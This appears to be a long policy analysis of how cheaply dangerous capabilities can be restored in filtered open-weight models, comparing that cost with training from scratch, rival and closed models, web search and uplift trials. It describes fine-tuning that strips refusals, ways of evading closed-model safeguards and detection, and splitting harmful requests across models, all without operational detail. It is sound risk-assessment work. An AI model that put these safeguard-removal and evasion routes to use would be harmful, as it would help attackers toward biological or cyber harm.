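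In chess, the withheld skill was responding to check, which comes up on about 7% of boards. After training a model on everything else, Marosi and Antal restored the training signal for this skill and counted the tokens the model needed to assign 60% of its probability to legal replies. They divided this count by the number of tokens that a model of the same size needed to reach the same level from random weights.

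Starting from the most advanced saved copy of each chess model, restoring the skill took at most 0.10 to 0.78% of the tokens needed to learn it from scratch. This leaves out 50 warm-up steps, in which the training program rebuilds its running averages and raises the learning rate. Including them raises the range to 3.1 to 7.5%. The lower range is more relevant to an attacker who is short of dangerous data, because the warm-up uses none of the withheld examples, while the higher range is closer to the total compute used. The warm-up is a fixed 6.6 million tokens (author's arithmetic), which is relatively large here because the 64-million-parameter model needs only about 110 million to learn the skill from random weights. It would hardly matter in a long attack on a large model.

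To test whether any trained network learns new things faster than a random one, whatever the subject, Marosi and Antal made a control rule by scrambling the labels of the chess moves in a fixed way. The scrambled rule had nothing to do with escaping check but was as difficult as the real one. From random weights, both rules took the same number of tokens to learn, to within 6%. From the trained models, the scrambled rule took 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens as the real one. Much of the trained models' advantage therefore comes from what they had already learned about check from the rest of the game.

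Some of the advantage over training from scratch seems to be general. In the most advanced copies of the 9.7-million-parameter models, the scrambled rule took 11 to 13 times as many tokens as the real one, but still roughly a tenth or less of the tokens needed to train from scratch (author's arithmetic).

Leaving the positions in the text could have made the withheld skill easier to pick up, so Marosi and Antal also trained models only on games in which no check ever occurs. At the first check in a game, these models gave the human player's move the top rank among the legal replies 65 to 68% of the time, compared with 68 to 71% for normally trained models. The filtered models were worse at telling legal moves from illegal ones, but they ranked the legal moves almost as well without having trained on any checks.

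Restoring the skill took a smaller share of the from-scratch tokens as the models made progress on everything else. Marosi and Antal predict this share from how well a model of the same size trained *with* the withheld data would perform at the same stage of progress. If the target is 60% and that model would be at 80%, the difference in log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), is about 1, which they call one logit of surplus. With no surplus, restoring the skill took 30% of the from-scratch tokens in chess, 24% in web text and 38% in SMILES. Each logit of surplus cut the share about tenfold in chess and web text and fourfold in SMILES.

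The filtered model's own score predicted cost much less well than the surplus did. Among models that scored near the bottom when the data returned, ranking pairs by this score gave the right order of cost 53% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 85% for the surplus. A developer who reports only that a filtered model fails a biology test has therefore said very little about how much it would cost to make the model pass. The score of an unfiltered twin would be more informative, if the developer can afford to train one.

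Marosi and Antal then repeated the test with two 7-billion-parameter models trained on web text, from which they withheld the capitals of countries. Starting from the last three saved copies, in order, one model reached the target with 15%, 11% and 1.8% of the tokens needed when training from scratch, and the other with 22%, 12% and 1.1%. Neither reached it from three earlier copies. The target was modest, a score of 0.20, when fully trained models ended at 0.33 and 0.39.

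They also filtered 97% of the documents about the programming language Rust out of the training data for another 7-billion-parameter model. The filtered model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for the unfiltered model. When they continued training it on the unfiltered data, the filtered model closed half of this gap with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy, three quarters with 3.4%, and nine tenths with 13%. Before this further training, 18% of the filtered model's attempts at small Rust programs compiled, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. After both models trained on 500 million more tokens, the figures were 37% and 41%.

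The Rust result depends on the 3% that the filter missed. The filter left in 259,000 tokens of Rust, and closing half the gap took only about 21,000 more (author's arithmetic). In total, the model had used 28% as much Rust as the unfiltered one. An attacker does not have to supply the Rust that the developer failed to remove, so 2.1% is the right figure for this model, but a tighter filter might have raised it considerably. In chess, models trained with 3% of the withheld examples left in needed only a quarter as much training to recover as models trained with none.

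These 7-billion-parameter models had very little training for their size. The Rust model was trained on about 4 billion tokens (author's arithmetic), less than 1% of what O'Brien and colleagues used for theirs. The share of training tokens needed for recovery falls as pretraining progresses, so a fully trained model should need a smaller share than these did. However, Marosi and Antal point out that O'Brien and colleagues' attack was very short relative to pretraining, while the Rust model's recovery took up to 13% of its training tokens. An attack of that relative length on O'Brien and colleagues' model would cost roughly $10,000 in GPU time (author's arithmetic), which is far more than $41 but only about an eighth of the cost of training from random weights.

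Marosi and Antal also found that chess models that had never received the training signal needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn the skill as models that had learnt it and then lost it, through unlearning or because the examples stopped. The unlearning methods therefore fell far short of the model retrained without that signal, which defines successful unlearning. But even the retrained model needed less than a hundredth as many tokens of the missing data as a model starting from random weights.

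### Rising in dollars, falling as a share

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford studied models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous capability. They removed medical material by deleting whole documents or by hiding individual medical tokens. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. By Marosi and Antal's account, this took less than 0.2% of the pretraining tokens. The share fell as the models grew, and Rathi and Radford found that it fell faster for models treated with RMU. At 1.8 billion parameters, the RMU model needed one thirteenth as many tokens as the model with hidden tokens and two thirds as many as the model with deleted documents.

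Yet the same paper's main finding is that filtering gets more effective with scale. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with hidden tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute, which would have about 20 million parameters (author's arithmetic). With deleted documents, the fraction was about 1/30. The fine-tuning results show that an attacker needs less than 1/500 of the pretraining compute, though the 7,000 figure could be misread as meaning that they need nearly all of it.

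The two findings are compatible because one concerns the model at release and the other concerns the model after the withheld examples are added back. Marosi and Antal explain both by general progress. As training goes on, a model without the examples falls further behind one that has them, but it also learns more of what it needs to catch up quickly.

The cost of restoring a capability can rise even as its share of the pretraining cost falls. Rathi and Radford trained larger models on proportionally more text, about 20 tokens per parameter, so pretraining compute grew with the square of model size. Their largest model is 30 times the size of their smallest and took nearly 900 times the pretraining compute. The share would have to fall by more than that factor for restoration to become cheaper in absolute terms. The shares in the table, 0.2% for the small model and 0.02% for the large one,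 are illustrative assumptions, and the author calculated the dollar figures at the earlier GPU prices.

| | 61 million parameters | 1.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training from random weights | $1.50 | $1,300 |
| Assumed share needed to restore | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Restoration cost *R* | 0.3 cents | 26 cents |
| Saving to the attacker, *A* − *R* | about $1.50 | about $1,300 |

By a fixed threshold, the larger model is better protected, because restoring the capability costs nearly 90 times as much as it does in the smaller model. But it is worse protected when compared with training from scratch, because restoration costs the attacker 1/5,000 as much as training instead of 1/500, and the release saves them $1,300 instead of $1.50. Neither model comes close to passing a serious test of either kind. If the same trend continued to models hundreds of times larger, though, the restoration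 cost might eventually reach a fixed threshold while the comparison with training from scratch kept getting worse.

Part of the rise in dollars comes from a moving target. Each filtered model has to catch up with an unfiltered model of its own size, and the larger one knows more medicine. (The protein models, whose restoration also took more compute as they grew, had the same kind of target.)

Marosi and Antal's results allow a rough estimate for when the target is the same pass mark for every size. At equal surplus, a model ten times larger needed about half the share of from-scratch tokens. Each token takes ten times as much compute to process, so total compute rises about fivefold if training from scratch takes a similar number of tokens at both sizes. (In the SMILES models, that number less than doubled while the size grew 17-fold.) But the larger model will usually have made more progress.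 If it is one logit further ahead, it needs about half as much compute as the small model at the rate for chess and web text, and about a third more at the rate for SMILES (author's arithmetic). The total compute needed to reach a given level can therefore rise or fall with size, and a developer who claims that scale protects a filtered model should say which target the claim assumes.

The falling share is not certain either. When Marosi and Antal removed astronomy, Rust or Chinese from models of 20 to 300 million parameters, 11 of the 12 models closed half of the gap with 1.9 to 7.5% of the domain's tokens, and the share showed no trend with size. It does seem well supported that restoration takes much less training than starting from random weights, and that the share falls as a given model makes progress.

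### Who could train from scratch

Most attackers could not afford to train a large model from scratch. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) judged that only large technology companies, states and well-funded start-ups could train a frontier model, at $10 million to $100 million in compute. They estimated that training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which was well behind the frontier, cost $1.7 million to $3.4 million. The cost of matching an older model falls quickly. By their figures, training a model as good as GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020 and could theoretically be done for $450,000 in 2022. A small company could afford the $75,000 needed to train O'Brien and colleagues' model, but that model is weak in biology even without a filter.

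Feng and colleagues assume an attacker who can pay for fine-tuning but not for large-scale further pretraining or instruction tuning. This attacker could not afford to train a model from scratch, so the from-scratch figures in the paper's table are not the price of an alternative open to them. If the attacker had no other source, the release would determine whether they had the capability, and *A* − *R* would badly understate that effect because it treats the alternative as something they could buy.

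A state or a large company could train its own model if none were released. The release saves it money and time, perhaps a great deal of both. Comparing with training from scratch is therefore realistic mainly for the attackers who need the released model least.

An attacker who wants a narrow capability can also avoid paying for a large model by training a small network on that task alone, as Henderson and colleagues' ten examples show in the extreme case. This does not work for a capability that requires broad knowledge and reasoning, such as helping a beginner through a long laboratory procedure. Training a narrow tool from scratch may cost thousands of dollars, while training a capable assistant costs many millions. An evaluator has to decide which one the attacker needs before dividing by its cost.

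A model passes the comparison test if restoring the capability costs at least as much as getting it from any one alternative, so a model that ties with training from random weights passes. Practically every model in these studies fails against random weights, but such a model could still pass against a cheaper alternative. For example, if restoration costs $5,000 and training from scratch costs $75,000, the model would still pass if the attacker could get the same capability from another source for $4,000.

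## Comparing with other models an attacker could use

Another AI model could be that $4,000 source. An attacker might download a different open-weight model that already has the capability, or pay for access to a closed one and get around its safeguards. A developer who relies on such an alternative has to show that the alternative is as good for the attacker's purpose and what it would cost to use. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI did a good deal to show that alternatives were as good, but little to show what they would cost.

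### OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, took the role of an attacker using their own company's model, gpt-oss. They imagined a technically skilled group with a seven-figure dollar budget for compute. The group could gather its own training data and train gpt-oss much further, but it could not build such a model from scratch, so the obvious substitute would be another developer's model.

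The researchers trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model could keep its general ability. They then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. This goes beyond restoring abilities, because it can add ones that OpenAI never removed.

OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and cut several biology datasets by about half, but this seems to have removed little capability for an attacker to restore. When Wallace and colleagues also trained o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model without the same cut, to stop refusing, the two models did about equally well on biology.

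For comparison, the researchers chose three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. In biology, they used an internal version of o3 that did not refuse requests. Their own biology tests covered errors in laboratory protocols and practical know-how that scientists rarely write down, and required long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. One test, TroubleshootingBench, consists of questions about 52 protocols that experts had used themselves and that are not online. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, helped run four more tests. For cybersecurity, the models had to break into deliberately vulnerable software and attack simulated networks.

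| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 1 point better | about level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in protocols | worse | slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on biological threats | worse | no clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | worse | better than all three |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | about level | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
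| Cybersecurity | level or worse | not compared |

The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest open model in biology, mostly by small margins. In cybersecurity, the extra training made no clear difference, and no model got through a simulated network without hints.

OpenAI also applied a fixed threshold, the "High" level of biological capability in its risk policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if it would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that level, so a model weaker than o3 should be below it too. This inference is weakest on SecureBio's tests, where the fine-tuned gpt-oss roughly equalled o3.

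Wallace and colleagues (2025) write that these results "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the ICLR conference version, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) say the results led them to believe that the "net new harm" from the release is limited. Neither version gives the comparison with rival models as the only reason for the release. The 2025 paper warns developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level in small steps.

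### The rivals did not get the same training

OpenAI gave gpt-oss the best training a specialist team could devise, then compared it with unmodified rival models that anyone could download. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates what an attacker could do with the rivals. The comparison therefore overstates what gpt-oss added.

Suppose a rival scores 52 on some test and gpt-oss scores 50, and further training lifts gpt-oss to 56 (these scores are invented). The published comparison would give gpt-oss a 4-point lead. But if the same training would have lifted the rival to 58, an attacker who could pay for it would have done better with the rival, and the release of gpt-oss would have added nothing on this test. The real gap of 3 to 5 points on SecureBio's tests could shrink or reverse in the same way.

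The comparison with browsing doesn't solve this. OpenAI estimated how DeepSeek R1 would do with a web browser by testing Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product that Perplexity has implied is based on R1. This gives some idea of what better tools can add to R1, but an attacker can't download the product, and Perplexity didn't build it to be good at tasks related to biological threats. SecureBio's tests also left out Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, because their developers released them after the analysis was complete. One of the two may have been a better alternative than DeepSeek.

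A fairer comparison is between the models as released, without browsing or further training. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model then matched or came close to gpt-oss's score. This supports OpenAI's conclusion that the added risk was small. The main comparison supports it too, because gpt-oss added little even with its rivals at a disadvantage, so it probably added less in reality.

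The comparison is also biased in the other direction. Wallace and colleagues say they may not have reached the model's maximum capability, because their training sets were small and their tools were basic. They also did not put the filtered documents back into the training data, although they think doing so might have helped. A better attack might have widened the gap between this model and the others, unless it worked equally well on them.

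Testing every model the same way would settle part of the comparison. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research group FAR.AI, offers software that tests a model before and after removing its safeguards. The software multiplies the share of hazardous-biology questions the model gets right by the share of dangerous requests it complies with. A model with 70% accuracy that complies with 10% of requests would score 7%. If removing the safeguards raised compliance to 95% and lowered accuracy to 68%, the model would score about 65%. A developer could run this test on its own model and on each rival, then compare the scores without safeguards. Those scores would still not include any capability a determined group could add by training the models on biology.

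### Scores are not costs

Even with equal treatment, the result would be a table of scores, but the comparison test needs costs. *R*(*L*) and *A*(*L*) denote the restoration cost and the alternative cost at capability level *L*. OpenAI fixed the budget and measured the level, whereas either test of restoration cost requires fixing the level and measuring the cost.

The absolute part of the study translates fairly well into a fixed test. If a seven-figure attack leaves the model below High, then *R*(High) is probably above a million dollars, and the model passes a test with *T* at $1 million. But someone else may know a cheaper attack, and seven figures is the imagined attacker's budget, not what OpenAI spent on its training.

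The marginal part is hard to restate in terms of cost. At any level that an unmodified rival already reaches, *A*(*L*) is little more than the cost of downloading and running the rival, so gpt-oss passes regardless of its own restoration cost. Above that level, *A*(*L*) also includes the cost of training the rival to gain the last few points, which nobody measured.

The gap between two models' test scores does not show whether the higher-scoring one would save an attacker money. In an invented example, DeepSeek scores 50 on a test, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scores 54, and a model becomes dangerous at 53. Training gpt-oss to reach 53 costs $150,000. If training DeepSeek to reach 53 costs $200,000, gpt-oss saves the attacker $50,000 and fails the comparison test. If it costs $100,000, gpt-oss passes. If a model instead becomes dangerous at 48, the attacker can use DeepSeek without any training.

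Two models with the same score can also differ in how easy they are to fine-tune and run, which Wallace and colleagues list among the factors their scores leave out. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to fine-tune and run, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced attackers. A small model may therefore add a good deal to what other attackers can do, even if a much larger model already matches its score.

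The number of attempts matters too. Wallace and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker privately searching published code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system are likely to attract attention.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the scores and costs of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of closed Anthropic models of similar ability. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices,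 so an attacker's actual costs could differ.

So an attacker's bill has a part they pay once and a part they pay for every task:

total cost = cost of restoring or evading safeguards + number of tasks × cost per task.

A thousand tasks would cost $15,170 with Opus 4.6 and $6,120 with GLM-5.2. An attacker could therefore spend about $9,000 restoring a capability in GLM-5.2 and pay no more in total than with Opus 4.6, even if they could use Opus without any trouble (author's arithmetic). For a single task the saving is $9, which almost any restoration cost would exceed. A developer who compares only the one-off costs will underestimate what a cheap open model is worth to someone who wants to run many attacks.

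### What a closed model really costs an attacker

OpenAI used o3 without refusals as an upper bound on what an attacker could get from closed models. Nobody outside the company can rent that version. An attacker has to use the public one, get around its safeguards and avoid being noticed. The cost is closer to

*A*<sub>closed</sub> = fees + work of evasion + (probability of detection × loss if detected).

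Suppose, using invented figures, that the fees are $500, the evasion takes $5,000 worth of work, and being caught would cost the attacker an amount they value at $1 million. The closed model then costs them $15,500 if the chance of detection is 1%, and $55,500 if it is 5%. An open model with a restoration cost of $20,000 passes the comparison test in the first case and fails it in the second. The result depends mostly on the probability of detection, which is the figure an outsider can estimate least well.

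Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had misused Claude, some of them "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own machine avoids the risk of being banned or reported in this way.

Refusals can also make a closed model a poor substitute. SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, found that GLM-5.2 trailed two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, by a few months on cyber and biology tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark with it. Although the three models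 are nearly equal in ability, an attacker who can't get past the refusals could use only GLM-5.2.

Some closed models refuse less firmly. In *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of how models handle risky biology questions, several older closed models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, score in the same low range as the open-weight models. An attacker would pick the least guarded model that is good enough, so we can learn little about *A* from how hard it is to evade the best-guarded one.

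That price can also change after the open model is released. *BioTIER* tested four frontier models in May 2026 and again in July, by which time three had moved markedly in the ranking and their safeguards had changed. An open model released after passing the comparison test in May might therefore fail it in July, and nobody can take back the weights.

### Combinations of models

Attackers can use several models together. *Adversaries can misuse combinations of safe models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) argues that models can be dangerous in combination even if each is safe alone. Wallace and colleagues cite it for the variant in which an attacker splits a harmful request into parts that look harmless and has a closed model with strong safeguards answer them. OpenAI's use of o3 without refusals makes a generous allowance for this route, because it assumes that the attacker can get every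 answer o3 could give.

But that only accounts for combinations among the alternatives. It does not show what gpt-oss adds as a partner. If *V* is what an attacker can achieve with a set of models, the contribution of a new one is

*V*(existing models and new model) − *V*(existing models),

which may be quite different from the new model's score minus the best existing score. Suppose that existing models together let an attacker complete 40% of some set of tasks, the new model alone manages 42%, and all of them together manage 55%. Comparing the new model with what was there before gives 2 points, but the release adds 15. If the new model's strengths are the same as the others', the release might add only those 2 points. (The percentages are invented.)

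One can't tell from separate scores which of these is closer to the truth. Wallace and colleagues list combining gpt-oss with other models among the methods they did not try that might have improved its performance. Testing every combination would be impossible, but a developer could test the new model together with the strongest open rival and the strongest closed one. This test would be most useful when the new model is weak overall but unusually good at one step, or when it is the first to do a step that the closed models refuse.

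### How cheaply the open rivals' safeguards come off

The cost of using an open-weight model includes the cost of removing its safeguards. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the American research institute RAND, said in an interview that her team had tested several open-weight models and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. The team also found that removing the safeguards was trivial and cheap. Guerra said "many capable actors" could do it, but she gave no figure for the cost. She also stressed that getting information from a model is one small step on a long path to a biological attack.

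Other tests had similar results. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that a team from the university and FAR.AI could remove the protections of all 21 leading open-weight models it tried. The Financial Times removed the protections of Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026).

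Many attackers won't have to do even that. Hugging Face, the largest public store of AI models, hosted more than 29,000 repositories that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards, according to a count by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism reported in CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. Most of these models are presumably small or old and of little use to a serious attacker. But whatever level of capability one of them reaches, someone else has already done the work of restoring it.

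The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* says that removing refusals from frontier-scale models is uncertain to work and can in many cases make the model worse. OpenAI was able to keep gpt-oss's abilities intact when it removed refusals, but it had the developer's own training methods and staff. I think both claims can be true if removal is cheap for ordinary models and for skilled groups, but less reliable when an amateur tries it on a very large model. An evaluator should therefore use a tested cost for each group of attackers and check that the altered model still works, instead of assuming that removing refusals is free for every open model.

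Suppose, though, that removing the safeguards from the best open rival takes almost no money or effort, and that this rival reaches level 60 on some scale. A new open model at or below that level passes the comparison test with any safeguard or none. Above 60, the attacker's next-best option is a closed model, with its refusals and monitoring, or a route that needs no model, so a safeguard on the new model can make a difference. Developers therefore have the most reason to make restoration costly when their model is ahead of every other open one, even if several closed models are far ahead of it.

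Tse and colleagues instead recommend the most intensive testing for open releases that exceed the closed frontier, and lighter measures for those well below it. This seems too lenient for a model that is well below the closed frontier but well above all other open models, because closed models are an alternative only for attackers who can get harmful assistance from them.

### The lag as a waiting time

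One way to measure how far closed models are ahead of open ones is to count the months between the release of an open model and that of the closed model with about the same performance. AISI did this for cybersecurity in July 2026, and so did its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Evaluator and tests | Open model | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
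|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, separate cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, separate cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in cybersecurity for open models released between January and September 2025. The gap therefore seems to have narrowed, though AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other subjects. It also considers the figure for network attacks weaker evidence because it had fewer of those tests.

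A single number for all subjects can be misleading. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, CAISI measured 91% for both GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, a newer closed model. On a test of building working attacks from known software flaws, GLM-5.2 scored little more than half as much as Opus 4.8. An evaluator who used the six-month average would overestimate the closed models' lead in science knowledge and perhaps underestimate their lead in building such attacks.

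The lag turns waiting into an alternative. An attacker who can't use the closed models can do nothing for a few months and then download an open model that is as good. If waiting *w* months costs the attacker *d* per month, then

*A*<sub>wait</sub> = *w* × *d* + cost of restoring and using the later model.

In an example with invented figures, a criminal group loses $10,000 for each month it waits for a later model, whose safeguards it can then remove for $5,000. Waiting five months would cost the group $55,000 in total. If a company openly released a frontier model now, and the group could restore the model's dangerous capability for $20,000, the release would save the group $35,000. A patient state with a ten-year programme may lose little by waiting (*d* close to zero), so the same release would save it almost nothing.

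Which lag to use depends on who is releasing. If a company with a closed frontier model is thinking of publishing the weights, the relevant wait is the time until an open model catches up, so about 4 to 7 months for cyber if the recent pattern holds. For a developer that already leads the open models, it is the time until the next open model of equal ability, which can be much shorter. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and its competitor Moonshot had announced the weights of Kimi K3 for the end of July. In government tests Kimi K3 scored 32% where GLM-5.2 had scored 24%, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports. By that measure GLM-5.2 gave attackers their capability roughly six weeks early, although it was four months or more behind the closed models. (Moonshot could of course have made the same argument about whoever came next.)

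A comparison that counts only the attacker's dollars also leaves out the value to everyone else of making the attacker wait. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools. Waiting five months might do a state no harm and still give defenders time to fix many of the flaws it hoped to exploit. In biology the same five months would probably achieve less, since vaccines and laboratory controls take longer than software updates.

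Z.ai announced in August 2026 that it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Tse and colleagues add that vetted security partners examined the model first. Two weeks is between 7% and 12% of a lag of 4 to 7 months (author's arithmetic), and holding back the weights delays attackers only if nobody else publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

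It is also unclear how well the past lag predicts the next one. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and AISI says its results don't predict whether open models will repeat them. If the earlier lag holds, an open equivalent would arrive between August and November 2026. Kimi K3 was not yet one. TechInformed reports that it never managed to run code of its own choosing in 41 tasks on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the best models in the comparison did so in 20 on average. Neither an attacker who plans to wait nor a developer who cites waiting as an alternative can be sure how long it will take.

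### Few rivals have been tested well enough

Most of these comparisons require knowing what an attacker could get out of the rival models, and for most open-weight models nobody has published that. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evaluations of 37 open-weight model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They proposed four evaluation practices suited to the particular risks of open weights. One family had been evaluated using all four, and most had been evaluated using none.

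Government testing fills only part of the gap. CAISI switched off the closed models' external safeguards to measure their full capability, but it tested every model with its built-in refusals in place. AISI did not try to measure the open models' full capability either, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. Neither institute measured how capable a group with the seven-figure budget OpenAI imagined could make GLM-5.2.

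The missing tests tend to make *A* look too high, because a cheap and capable rival can go unnoticed if nobody has tested it, and a new release then seems to add more than it does. But a developer who fills the gap with rivals' own claims can underestimate what the release adds. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, while CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on its own private software test. Another company that used Z.ai's figure as its baseline would have overestimated the free alternative available to attackers, and might have released a stronger model as a result.

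## Comparing with web search and hired experts

The last two alternatives, web search and hired experts, need no AI model. Searching the web is nearly free, but someone relying on it may fail many times before succeeding, and those failures cost money. Estimating the cost of this route requires knowing how much more often people succeed with a model than without one.

### How an uplift trial works

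Uplift trials are designed like clinical trials. Researchers randomly assign participants to two groups, one with a language model and the internet, the other with the internet alone. Both groups attempt a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill and motivation, so a large difference in results probably comes from the model. Before the trial starts, the researchers register its primary endpoint, the main outcome they will judge it by, because otherwise they could measure twenty outcomes and report whichever came out best.

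Anthropic says it chose its control group because a model should be compared with "the most easily accessible alternative", which is the internet. An attacker deciding whether to restore a model's dangerous capability faces the same comparison, since they can search the web either way.

Early trials tested only written work. In 2024 RAND had small teams plan a biological attack with or without a language model, and OpenAI set written tasks for 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Neither found that a model gave a statistically significant advantage over the internet. A year later, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven AI developers, Anthropic, with such a trial. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, and some groups used a version of Claude without safeguards. In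 groups that small, one unusually able participant can change the result.

### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model helps people do physical laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless laboratory virus over 39 four-hour sessions, with no human guidance. The researchers gave 77 of them the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and switched off the safety classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use the internet, but with all AI tools blocked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced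 them.

The primary endpoint was completing the three central tasks. Four people with models managed it (5.2%), and five without (6.6%).

The models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they actually saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12.4% (author's arithmetic). The team's own commentary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, says that one or two lucky participants could swing the main result.

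Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis post hoc, after choosing the primary endpoint, so it carries less weight. The interval is consistent with AI access lowering the success rate somewhat or more than doubling it.

Some of the detailed results suggest that the models helped modestly. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. They succeeded at growing cells 69% of the time, compared with 55% for people without models, and did so about six days sooner. They did no better at assembling DNA, where the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Heavy users of the models did no better at growing cells than light users, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any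 single model.

One explanation for the weak result is that the participants lacked tacit knowledge, which comes mostly from practice. But SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. The trial may therefore understate how much today's models would help a novice, since a better model can make fewer mistakes even if it can't replace practice.

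### Why people gained more on written tasks

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger effect with models of the same generation. The study gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised accuracy about three and a half times, from about 5% to over 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, not a ratio of accuracies.

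The two results are compatible if the models are much better at answering questions than at guiding someone through laboratory work. In a written test, a participant can hand in the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, and that on most of the tests the best model did better alone than novices did with its help. In a laboratory, someone has to carry out the answer and notice when it is wrong, and noticing errors is hard for a novice.

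The control groups also differed. Most participants in Zhang and colleagues' written tests were staff paid by the hour with no bonus for good answers, so those with only a search engine had little reason to persist. Hong and colleagues paid a bonus for completing the trial. Zhang and colleagues also randomly assigned only 47 of their participants, while the other ten alternated between working with and without models.

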